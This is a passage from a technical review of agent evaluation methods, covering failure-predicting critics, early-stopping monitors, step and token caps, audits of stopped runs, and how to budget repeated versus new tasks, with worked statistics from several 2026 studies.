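Another response to an alarm is to correct the agent and let it carry on. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict failure from individual steps. Its AUROC was 0.94 on held-out steps from 21 tasks. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60 per cent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

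On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64.0 per cent of the time without the critic and at most 38.5 per cent with it, a loss of at least 25.5 points. GLM-4.7 scored 70.3 per cent both without the critic and with the best version of it. On the harder GAIA questions, the critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by at least 30 points.

An accurate critic can do this much damage because an intervention changes the run. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

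p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive only when p·r > (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d).

If intervention breaks successful runs as often as it repairs failed ones, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring p, r and d in a trial of about 50 tasks before using a critic. For Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, they found that p was 89 per cent, r was 12 per cent and d was 56 per cent. Intervention should help here because p is above the threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82 per cent. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

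The trial got the direction right, but its estimate of d was rough. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so there were few successes to disrupt, and the percentages suggest that the 56 per cent figure comes from 9 runs out of 16. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, which would put the threshold between 71 and 87 per cent.

The same condition explains the results for restarts. Of the 194 runs that Wang and colleagues stopped at the loosest setting, 58.8 per cent failed. For a restart from scratch, r is 20.2 per cent and d is 27.5 per cent, which puts the threshold at 57.7 per cent, so restarting gains almost nothing. Keeping the old edits lowers the threshold to about 23 per cent. A better monitor would raise p among the stopped runs, but keeping the edits made far more difference here.

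On HotpotQA, nearly all of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. A single rollback at that point often led it to abandon the right answer and start searching. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time on its own, compared with 53.0 per cent when interventions were allowed only after step 5 and 54.0 per cent with the critic at its best threshold.

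Even perfect prediction would have helped only modestly. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the critic intervened only in HotpotQA runs that were going to fail, the success rate would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, but would take twice the computation and require a perfect judge of finished runs.

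More detailed advice can also do harm. The feedback method from *When Agents go Astray* had helped a weaker coding agent. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser, and it raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. Both changes are at the edge of statistical significance, but the pattern is expected, since a stronger agent has fewer failures for advice to repair and more successes for it to disrupt.

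### Waiting until the run ends

A developer can also let every run finish and then decide whether to try again. This doesn't shorten the first attempt, but the developer can use signals from the end of the run, which are much more accurate than earlier ones. In *Last Step Matters*, a rule that flagged web-research runs with confidence below 90 caught 76 per cent of failures when applied at the end, and 88 per cent of the runs it flagged had failed. The same rule flagged about nine runs in ten when applied halfway through, which is too many to be useful.

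The researchers then compared two ways of acting on confidence. The method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops below 80 during a run. The other method lets the agent finish and, if its confidence is then below 90, restarts the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts. With a similar number of steps, retrying after completion gave higher accuracy for both models and on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with further attempts.

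A false alarm is also less harmful at this point, because it leads to an extra attempt while the finished answer still exists. However, the agent could respond to the note by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. These results come from web research, where a new attempt starts from the same place as the old one. This is not the case in tasks with lasting outside effects.

Waiting may suit strong agents particularly well, because stopping many of their failed runs early would save little. In *CURA*, the main agent declared the task complete in 64 of its 71 failures and ran out of steps in only six. A much weaker agent with seven billion parameters reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs, so even a simple rule based on run length could save many steps. Catching most of the main agent's failures would require checking whether the finished work is correct.

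## How cutting runs short changes benchmark scores

A benchmark needs a result for every run, including runs that stopped early. An evaluator can count those runs as failures, record a monitor's prediction as the result, or leave them out, and each choice changes the score differently.

### What a fixed cap takes away

Most agent benchmarks have a cap, which is a limit on steps, tokens or time that the evaluator sets before the run starts. A run that reaches the cap without finishing usually counts as a failure. Compared with letting every run finish, this lowers the score by

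(share of runs stopped at the cap) × (share of those that would have succeeded).

Cutting runs short lowers the scores of slow but capable agents the most. Suppose agent A solves 60 per cent of tasks with unlimited steps, but a third of its successes take more than 50 steps. Agent B solves 50 per cent, and only a tenth of its successes take that long. With a cap of 50 steps, A scores 40 per cent and B scores 45 per cent, so the cap reverses their ranking.

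Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the score. For a customer who will never pay for more than 50 steps, B is the better choice. The capped score is biased only as a measure of what the agents could do with more steps.

The share of runs that hit the cap gives only an upper limit on how much the cap lowers the score, because some of those runs, such as ones stuck repeating the same steps, would fail under any cap. To measure the actual loss, an evaluator has to let some runs continue past the cap.

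### Caps that change the order

*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of reordering. The agents answered questions about past conversations by calling a memory system, and an answer counted only if it was correct and the agent had stayed within a set number of calls. The table shows success rates for the small model Qwen3-8B on 2,000 questions, with 400 irrelevant conversations added to the memory.

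| Memory system | Up to 2 calls | Up to 3 calls | Up to 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| LiCoMemory | 52.2% | 53.6% | 63.1% |

HippoRAG retrieves everything in a single pass, so the cap doesn't affect it. LiCoMemory, which lets the agent follow leads over several calls, is six points behind HippoRAG with a cap of two calls and five points ahead with a cap of five. 38.6 per cent of LiCoMemory's runs exceeded the two-call cap, and more than a quarter of those reached the right answer within five calls. The cap mattered much less for the larger Qwen3-32B, which needed fewer calls. Its success rate with LiCoMemory rose only from 78.5 to 81.5 per cent, well above HippoRAG's 63.5 at every cap.

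*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects among commercial models. The benchmark has agents work on 3D scenes, for example by arranging furniture to match a photograph, and gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. Each agent's work was scored at checkpoints corresponding to caps between 10 and 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points across that range, and the agents' ranking changed. Even the smallest rise was larger than the 11.6-point gap between first and last place on the published leaderboard.

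The effect of a larger cap varied greatly by task. Scores for working out where a camera had stood rose by 51.3 points on average, with gains of 15.7 points for one agent and 79.2 for another. Scores for reproducing how a door or drawer opens changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points. A larger cap can lower a score because the researchers grade the work as it stands when the run ends, and an agent can make its work worse by continuing.

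Agents also differ in how much of the step cap they use. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83 per cent of its permitted steps on average and GPT-5.4 at medium effort used 33 per cent, though their overall scores were almost equal at 48.9 and 48.7. A tighter cap would presumably lower Opus's score more.

Grading an agent's files at the cutoff, even if it has not submitted them, can remove part of the penalty for slow agents. In the 45-step run on the backslash bug, the correct fix was in place from step 23. With a 30-step cap, the run would fail under the usual rule because the agent had not submitted anything, but it would count as a success if an evaluator ran the official tests on the files at step 30.

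A step cap also allows some scaffolds to do more work than others. Zhao and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 through Anthropic's own Claude Code software with the same step limits, and it scored 34.6 overall instead of 39.5. The two scaffolds divide image reading, editing and rendering into steps differently, but they also use different prompts, so the difference in steps may explain only part of the gap.

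### Caps that change little

Reaching the token limit often is weak evidence that the limit is too low. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two open models, E and F, on hacking challenges. Each model attempted each task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, Model E reached the limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate.

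Model F reached the limit in only 19 per cent of its failures on Cybench, because it usually called a tool for giving up long before then. For both models, the benefit of extra tokens diminished before one million. Many of Model E's runs were evidently using tokens without getting closer to a solution. A reader who saw only the 81 per cent figure could easily have concluded that the benchmark score understated the model's ability.

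In *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents search for scientific papers and answer a chain of questions about the papers' figures and tables, with a cap on the steps for each question. Raising the cap from 5 to 10 steps increased success and sharply reduced failures caused by the cap, but raising it from 10 to 15 brought little or no further gain.

The lower cap probably reduced scores so much because a chain counts as solved only if every answer is right. If a cap spoils 5 per cent of answers, independently of one another, it will spoil at least one answer in 23 per cent of five-question chains. The researchers reduced the effect by giving agents that reached the cap one last chance to answer.

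In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) varied the step cap and the token limit per turn for agents solving arithmetic word problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. They tested two models with step caps of 25, 50 and 150 and two token limits, repeating the same 30 problems three times under each combination.

Nemotron-3-ultra missed 71 of its 540 attempts. Only 12 were wrong answers, and the other 59 were runs that hit a limit or ended without an answer. At the lower token limit, tripling the step cap from 50 to 150 raised the number of correct answers only from 75 to 79 out of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. If the unfinished runs had been close to finishing, larger caps should have helped much more. The model's best result, 82 out of 90, came with the smallest step cap and the larger token limit. The second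 model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 27 to 29 problems in every repetition, whatever the limits.

With the standard limits of 50 steps and 1,024 tokens, nemotron-3-ultra solved 21 of the 30 problems on the first attempt and 27 on each of the two repeats. The first attempt alone would have suggested that changing the limits could gain six problems, but most of that difference was random variation.

### Caps applied after the run

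Many of these results come from simulated caps. Seah and colleagues recorded each run's token use, then counted the run as a success under a smaller limit only if it had succeeded within that limit. Shao and colleagues also let every run finish before applying their limit, and they distinguish this method from stopping a run when it reaches the limit.

If the agent doesn't know about the cap, a simulated cap gives the same result on average as a real one, because the agent would behave the same way until it was cut off. An agent that knows about the cap can plan around it. For example, the agent that fixed the backslash bug spent its last 22 steps testing. If it had known it had only 30 steps, it could have tested less and submitted the fix in time, but its run would count as a failure under a simulated cap of 30.

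Simulated caps therefore probably underestimate what an informed agent can do under a tight limit. They could also overestimate it, since an agent that knows it has few steps may rush or give up on a task it could have solved. Measuring the effect requires new runs in which the agent is told the limit.

Simulation also can only test limits lower than the one used in the original run. A run that stopped at 2.5 million tokens shows how the agent would have done with one million, but not with five million, so the institutes needed a second set of runs to test the higher limit.

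### Recording a prediction instead of a result

EarlyEval records its own prediction as the result of each run it stops, so only its wrong predictions can change the score. A run that it stops as a success but that would have failed adds one success too many, and a run that it stops as a failure but that would have succeeded removes one. On average, the score changes by

bias = P(stopped as success, would fail) − P(stopped as failure, would succeed).

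Each term is the share of runs stopped with a given prediction, multiplied by that prediction's error rate. On SWE-bench Verified, with a confidence threshold of 0.95, the bias is 20.4% × 6.1% − 14.4% × 3.3%, or about +0.8 percentage points, which is the average shift Shi and colleagues report.

EarlyEval used only its predictions of failure to compare rankings on Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon, because its predictions of success were less reliable there. This makes the first term zero, so the bias can only be negative. The table compares the formula's results with the reported shifts, in percentage points. The rank correlation compares the ranking with early stopping to the ranking from full runs.

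| Test | Bias from the formula | Reported average shift | Shifts of the top three agents | Rank correlation | Agents with unchanged rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.4, −0.4, −0.2 | 0.991 | 81% |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen model | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.6, −1.2, −4.6 | 0.959 | 59% |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen scaffold | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4, −2.8, −1.4 | 0.994 | 70% |
| Toolathlon | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.9, −2.2, −1.2 | 0.994 | 70% |

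The formula is true by definition, so the match shows only that the published figures are consistent. An evaluator can use the formula to calculate the bias from a monitor's error rates on past runs.

The formula subtracts one term from the other, so the bias can be small even when many results are wrong. With a threshold of 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives a bias of +2.2 points, but EarlyEval records the wrong result for about 9.5 per cent of all runs. The lower threshold raises the share of steps saved from 26 to 63 per cent.

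Even a monitor that rarely stops a run can distort scores if its errors don't cancel out. A simple linear classifier, tested in place of EarlyEval's decision trees, stopped only 9.7 per cent of runs but predicted the wrong outcome for 56 per cent of those. Agents' scores moved up or down by an average of 5.5 points. Wrong predictions affected about 5.4 per cent of all runs (9.7 × 0.56), so nearly all the errors for any one agent must have gone in the same direction.

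### Single agents and rankings

Some agents' scores can also shift more than the average. On Terminal-Bench with unseen models, scores fell by an average of 2.0 points, but OpenHands running Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6.

The rankings mostly held, although a high rank correlation allows more movement than it seems to. For n agents, if d is the number of places each one moves, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

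On SWE-bench Verified, three of the 16 agents changed rank. If one agent moves past two others, the squared rank changes sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which gives the reported ρ of 0.991. On Terminal-Bench with unseen models, 15 of the 37 agents changed rank. A ρ of 0.959 implies that the squared rank changes sum to about 346, so at least one of the 15 must have moved five places or more.

Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions of an agent during development, and full runs for any score a developer intends to publish. The rank correlations only partly support the first use, because they come from pools that mix weak and strong agents, which are easy to tell apart. But a developer often wants to know whether a new prompt is one point better than the old one. The bias may be similar for two versions of the same agent and so largely cancel out when they are compared, but the published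 results don't test this.

If an agent solves 60 per cent of 500 tasks in a single pass, the standard error of its score is about 2.2 points. A bias of one point is less than half that, but averaging over repeated passes reduces only the random error, so the bias remains.

### Why a stronger agent may lose more

In all four tests, early stopping was worse for the top three agents than for the average agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three lost 0.7 points on average, while the whole group gained 0.8. One would expect this if a monitor judged strong agents by the record of weaker ones.

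A monitor's predictions reflect how often past agents succeeded from similar partial runs. If a new agent recovers better from the same position, more of the runs the monitor stops as failures would have succeeded, and fewer of the runs it stops as successes would have failed. Both changes lower the agent's recorded score relative to its true score.

If a new agent's odds of success were four times the average agent's at every point where EarlyEval stops a run, the error rate on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 3.3 to 12.0 per cent for predicted failures and fall from 6.1 to 1.6 per cent for predicted successes. If EarlyEval still stopped 20.4 per cent of runs as predicted successes and 14.4 per cent as predicted failures, the bias would change from +0.8 to −1.4 points (20.4% × 1.6% − 14.4% × 12.0%). The real change might be smaller, because a stronger agent would probably also trigger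 fewer predictions of failure.

The Terminal-Bench results suggest that an agent's strength matters more than how unfamiliar it is to the monitor. The top three agents in both tests used Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed every run by the agent's own model from the monitor's training data, these agents lost 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.0 for all agents. When they instead removed runs with the same scaffold, the monitor could still learn from other Opus runs, and the top agents lost 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for all agents. In both cases, the top agents lost about 1.6 times as much as the average agent.

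None of these tests involves a large jump in ability, because EarlyEval trained on agents from roughly the same generation as the one it judged. A monitor that a team keeps using as models improve could do worse. If an agent solves 93 per cent of tasks, the monitor's mistakes could lower its score far more than they could raise it, because only 7 per cent of tasks are failures that could be wrongly counted as successes.

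### Leaving unfinished runs out

Dropping unfinished runs instead of counting them as failures assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the finished ones. In a larger test by Adeniji and colleagues, nemotron-3-ultra gave the right answer in 83.1 per cent of 1,000 runs, which ranked it seventh of eight models. Of the other runs, 79 hit the step limit and 49 stopped without an answer. Dropping those 128 runs would raise its accuracy to 95.3 per cent, above the top model's 94.5 per cent, which counts all of that model's runs.

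The higher figure is almost certainly an overestimate. Even if all 79 runs that hit the step limit had reached the right answer, the model would have scored only 91.0 per cent.

The error in the score depends on how the unfinished runs are counted and how they would have ended. Let u be the share of unfinished runs, s the success rate of the finished ones, and q the success rate the unfinished ones would have had. If every run had finished, the score would be (1 − u)s + uq. Counting unfinished runs as failures makes the score too low by uq, and dropping them makes it too high by u(s − q). Dropping them is therefore more accurate only when q is more than half of s.

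For nemotron-3-ultra, the unfinished runs would have to succeed more than 48 per cent of the time. In the smaller experiment, tripling the step cap added four correct answers, equal to about 31 per cent of the 13 runs that had been unfinished. This is weak evidence for counting unfinished runs as failures.

Dropping runs sometimes gives a clearly more accurate score. In a chemistry test, the server software often failed to read requests from gpt-oss-20b when the model asked for several lookups at once. The model's accuracy was 52 per cent with those runs counted as failures and 97 per cent with them dropped. Four other models scored between 93 and 100 per cent on the same questions, so 97 per cent is probably much closer to its true accuracy. That figure may still be slightly too high, because questions that need several lookups are likely to be harder.

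### Why the cause of a stop matters

Raghu and colleagues distinguish between administrative and informative stopping. A stop is administrative when something outside the run causes it, such as a fixed limit on steps or computation, and informative when the run's own progress causes it, as when a monitor stops a run that looks likely to fail.

Their definition of an administrative stop has two conditions. First, for a given task, where the limit falls must be independent of where the run would have reached its outcome. A cap of 30 steps meets this condition because it is 30 whatever the agent does. Second, once an observer knows the prefix, learning that the run stopped there must not help them predict whether it would have succeeded.

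A monitor breaks the first condition because its stopping point depends on what happens in the run. It can still meet the second if it uses only the prefix, because the saved prefix contains everything that led to the stop. Evaluators can then correct the bias by letting some of the flagged runs finish.

An administrative stop, such as a step limit, can still remove an unusual set of runs. Raghu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B attempt 500 WebShop tasks. They excluded 192 runs that ended because the model's output was malformed, which they treated as informative stops. Of the remaining 308 runs, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. The stopped runs lasted 30 steps on average and the finished ones about 10, so the stopped runs probably involved harder tasks. An evaluation that used only finished runs would have left out nearly half of the 308, and the agent's stated confidence, which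 differed by only 0.007 between the two groups, would not have shown that the missing runs were different.

### Scoring forecasts for unfinished runs

The same problem affects any test of a progress signal. The Trajectory Proper Score, which rewards honest forecasts at every step, needs to know whether the run succeeded. For a run that stopped at step Z, Raghu and colleagues replace the missing outcome with the continuation-success probability at that point, q_Z. With the log score, a forecast F_t then earns

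q_Z log F_t + (1 − q_Z) log(1 − F_t).

If q_Z is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 at the last step scores −0.61 and a forecast of 0.6 scores −0.79, so the honest forecast scores higher. Honest forecasts also score best at earlier steps, because the average of q_Z over everything that might happen next equals the current q_t.

This exact version takes a lot of work because it requires estimating q_Z, for example by continuing the run many times. A simpler version sets q_Z to zero and scores every stopped run as a failure. The best forecast is then the chance of succeeding before the cap. That is the right target when the cap is part of the task, but it underestimates the chance of success without a cap.

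On WebShop, the agent's stated confidence, corrected for overconfidence, scored −0.816 on finished runs alone. Including the stopped runs with the simpler method raised the score to −0.657. The forecasts hadn't improved, but the added runs had fairly low forecasts and counted as failures, which made those forecasts look accurate.

The two averages imply that the stopped runs scored about −0.48, which is what a forecast of 0.38 earns on a failed run. If 38 per cent of those runs would have succeeded if allowed to finish, the same forecast would average −0.66 on them, and the improvement would shrink from 0.159 to about 0.07. It would disappear only if about 69 per cent would have succeeded. The improvement is therefore probably real, but more than half of it could come from treating every stopped run as a failure.

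Including the stopped runs also changed how the signals compared. One signal, based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote, had an average forecast above 0.5, and its score fell by 2.07, while the other signals' scores rose. Comparing only finished runs would have hidden how overconfident that signal was on long runs.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes a parallel problem in reinforcement learning. Developers often cut practice runs off after a fixed time. If the learning algorithm treats the cut as a real ending, it undervalues positions just before the limit. When the limit exists only for convenience in training, the paper proposes replacing the missing future reward with the estimated value of the last position, much as the exact score uses q_Z. When the limit is part of the task, it proposes giving the agent the remaining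 time as an input, because the same position is worth less when little time is left.

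## How to budget full-length runs

An evaluator who can't run every attempt to its natural end needs to set a cap high enough not to distort the score, check any runs that a monitor stops, and divide the remaining money between new tasks and repeated attempts. The cap comes first because, if it is too low, repeating runs makes the estimate more precise without correcting the distortion.

### Setting the cap from a pilot

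A pilot is a small set of runs with a token limit far above any the evaluator expects to use. The outcome and token count of each run are enough to simulate every lower limit. The evaluator plots success rate against token limit and sets the limit where the curve flattens.

The curve can't extend beyond the budget of the runs behind it. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested security agents, DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs on the Cybench hacking challenges had a low budget cap. The model seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but there were hardly any higher budgets to compare.

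Plotting the budget on an ordinary axis can make a rising curve look flat. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, ran hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the budget. If each doubling adds three points, going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds as much as going from 8 to 16 million, but the second step is eight times as wide on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, both steps have the same width and the curve is a straight line. A practical way to tell whether success is still rising is to check how much the last doubling added.

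A small pilot can miss late successes. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. A pilot of 20 tasks drawn at random from such a set would include none of these late-solved tasks 19 per cent of the time (0.92²⁰). Even if none of 100 independent pilot runs succeeds between two token caps, the true rate of such successes could be almost 3 per cent.

The pilot should therefore include plenty of the longest tasks, where a cap does the most damage. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, this minimum grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model completed one simulated network attack,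 which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A flat curve can also have causes that a larger budget won't fix. Long histories eventually exceed what a model can read at once, so AISI gave its agents a tool that condenses older material. Without one, the curve might level off because of the scaffold rather than the model. Faulty tasks have a similar effect. In the joint exercise by Seah and colleagues, the prompt for one hacking task named a file that didn't exist, and four of ten attempts failed as a direct result.

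A high token cap costs less than its size suggests because many runs end long before reaching it. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

The security company Irregular, which ran similar tests with AISI, proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at very small budgets because few runs succeed, then falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to hopeless runs. AISI suggests setting the cap where the cost per success is lowest. That suits a buyer who wants cheap solutions, but it can understate what the agent can do. Suppose 100 runs cost $400 and produce 40 successes under one cap, and cost $600 and produce 50 successes under a higher one. The cost per success rises from $10 to $12, so a buyer following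 this rule would choose the lower cap, even though the success rate is ten percentage points higher under the other.

### What evaluators do about token limits

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and plots success against budget. It treats a score that is still rising at the budget cap as a lower bound. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget doesn't help a model solve harder tasks. The table lists AISI's published comparisons, and the last row gives a result from Seah and colleagues.

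| Test | Change in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | 10 to 50 million | about 8% of tasks solved only above 10 million |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | 10 to 100 million | gains of up to 59%, no plateau |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro | 1 to 10 million | about 25% better performance |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 to 5 million | about 22% better performance |
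| HealthBench (medical questions) | above the usual budget | no gain |
| Cybench, open Model E | 2.5 to 5 million | almost no gain |

AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak or absent. This fits most of the table but not the last row, where the model itself seems to have been the limit, since a hacking agent can usually test whether an attack worked. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so the pilot needs repeating with each generation because a cap that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for its successor.

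Evaluators can still choose a low cap deliberately, as AISI does when it measures time horizons on hacking tasks. A time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, popularised the measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates the expert time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from it. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates their ability.

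A fixed low token cap understates both what agents can do and how fast they are improving. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raised AISI's estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60 per cent steeper.

According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the models in METR's 2025 study of time horizons had no time limit and a generous token limit, so they failed only by submitting wrong answers. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks. No single token limit suits every model and benchmark, and time horizons measured under different limits aren't directly comparable.

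### Auditing the runs that a monitor stops

When an evaluator records a monitor's predictions as results, the bias depends on the monitor's error rates, which the evaluator knows only from earlier agents. An audit measures the monitor's errors on the agent under test. Each time the monitor would stop a run, the evaluator instead lets it continue to the end with probability π. Choosing at random at that moment avoids having to restore the run's files and servers later.

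Let Z_i be the result recorded for run i, which is the monitor's prediction if it stopped the run and the real outcome if it did not. Let Y_i be the outcome the run has when it reaches its end, and let R_i be 1 if the evaluator audited the run and 0 otherwise. For N runs,

corrected score = (1/N) Σ [Z_i + (R_i/π)(Y_i − Z_i)].

The second term is nonzero only for stopped runs that were audited and whose prediction was wrong. Each such error changes the total by 1/π. If a quarter of stopped runs are audited, each error found counts four times, because on average three others like it go unnoticed.

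The correction is unbiased no matter how poor the monitor is. R_i equals 1 with probability π, so R_i/π averages 1 and the expression in square brackets averages Y_i. Survey statisticians call this design double sampling, and machine-learning researchers call a closely related method prediction-powered inference.

The price of the correction is noise. The variance of R_i/π is (1 − π)/π, and only wrong predictions contribute to it. If the monitor made K wrong predictions, the audit adds a standard error of

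√[K(1 − π)/π] / N.

At the rates Shi and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval would stop 174 of 500 runs, calling 102 successes and 72 failures. About 5 per cent of those 174 calls would be wrong, so K is about 8.7. If the evaluator audits one run in four, the added standard error is √(8.7 × 3)/500, or about 1.0 percentage point.

Suppose the recorded score is 60.8 per cent, and the audit finds two predicted successes that failed and one predicted failure that succeeded. The net error is one success too many. Because the audit covers a random quarter of the runs, we multiply this error by four, which lowers the score by 4/500, to 60.0 per cent. A different random quarter could give a different correction, and about 8 per cent of such audits would find no errors.

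This audit is barely worth doing for a single pass. It removes an average bias of 0.8 points but raises the score's standard error from about 2.2 points to 2.4. Without the audit, the typical error from noise and bias together would be √(2.2² + 0.8²), or 2.3 points. The audit is more useful when averaging several passes, which reduces the noise it adds but not the bias it removes. With two passes, the added noise is already down to 0.7 points, slightly less than the 0.8 points of bias.

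Shi and colleagues' monitor saved 26 per cent of steps. Auditing a quarter of the stopped runs uses up about a quarter of that saving, leaving 19.5 per cent. A simpler way to save as much is to skip a random 19.5 per cent of the tasks and run the rest in full. The next table compares the noise from each method for an agent that solves 60 per cent of tasks.

| Share of stopped runs audited | Steps saved | Noise added by the audit | Noise from dropping tasks instead |
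|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.4% | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 25% | 19.5% | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 13.0% | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

An audit of less than about a quarter is worse than running fewer tasks, which needs no monitor. The monitor looks somewhat better if input tokens make up most of the bill, because EarlyEval saved 32.7 per cent of them.

An unfamiliar agent needs a larger audit, because the 5 per cent error rate may not hold for an agent much stronger than those EarlyEval trained on. Even if all 43 audited runs of a new agent matched their predictions, the true error rate could still be nearly 7 per cent. A sensible approach is to complete every stopped run at first, then complete a smaller share once the error rate is known. The correction remains unbiased as long as the evaluator sets π before each draw and weights each error using the π that applied to it.

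Success rates are even harder to estimate when successes are rare. Suppose an agent would solve 10 of 500 tasks, and the monitor stops three of those ten runs as failures. If the evaluator audits a random quarter of the stopped runs by finishing them, there is a 42 per cent chance of missing all three successes, which leaves a score of 7. If the audit finds one, that success counts as four because only a quarter of the stopped runs were checked, and the score becomes 11. The evaluator should run every task to the end when a single success matters, as in a test of whether a model can carry out a dangerous attack at all.

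### Repeats or new tasks

Scores from complete runs are noisy too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. Each of the 12 combinations made ten passes over the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

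Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

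This randomness sets the number of passes an evaluator needs to compare two versions of an agent. If one pass has a standard deviation of σ and the true difference is δ, each version needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

passes to detect the difference four times in five at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a σ of 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine passes per version and a one-point improvement takes 36. At about $800 per pass, the two comparisons would cost roughly $14,000 and $58,000.

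Evaluators should run everything in full for close comparisons, because early stopping with an audit takes more steps in total. Auditing a quarter of the stopped runs adds 1.0 point of noise to each pass, which raises σ from 1.5 to 1.8 and the number of passes needed to detect a two-point difference from nine to 13. Each pass uses 19.5 per cent fewer steps, but 13 of them use as many steps as 10.5 full passes, which is more than the nine needed without early stopping. Skipping the audit would leave a bias that may differ between the two versions by as much as the improvement itself.

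Whether to buy repeats or new tasks depends on what the score is for. With N tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the score is

σ_T²/N + σ_R²/(Nm).

Here σ_T² measures how much pass rates differ between tasks, and σ_R² how much the outcome varies between attempts at the same task. Repeating tasks shrinks only the second term, while adding new ones shrinks both. The table applies this to Devstral-2, an open model. It solved 63.5 per cent of tasks with one of the scaffolds, and the standard deviation between passes was 1.1 points.

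| Design | Total runs | Standard error as a measure of similar tasks in general | Noise from randomness between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, once each | 500 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 500 tasks, twice each | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 500 tasks, ten times each | 5,000 | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |

Running an agent once on each of 1,000 different tasks gives a better estimate of how well it does on this kind of work than running it ten times on each of 500, and takes a fifth as many runs. When you compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks, most of the difference in difficulty cancels out, and the last column matters more. Repeats then help as much as new tasks, and they are often the only option because the benchmark has a fixed number of tasks. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over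 the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, as expected once differences between tasks account for most of it.

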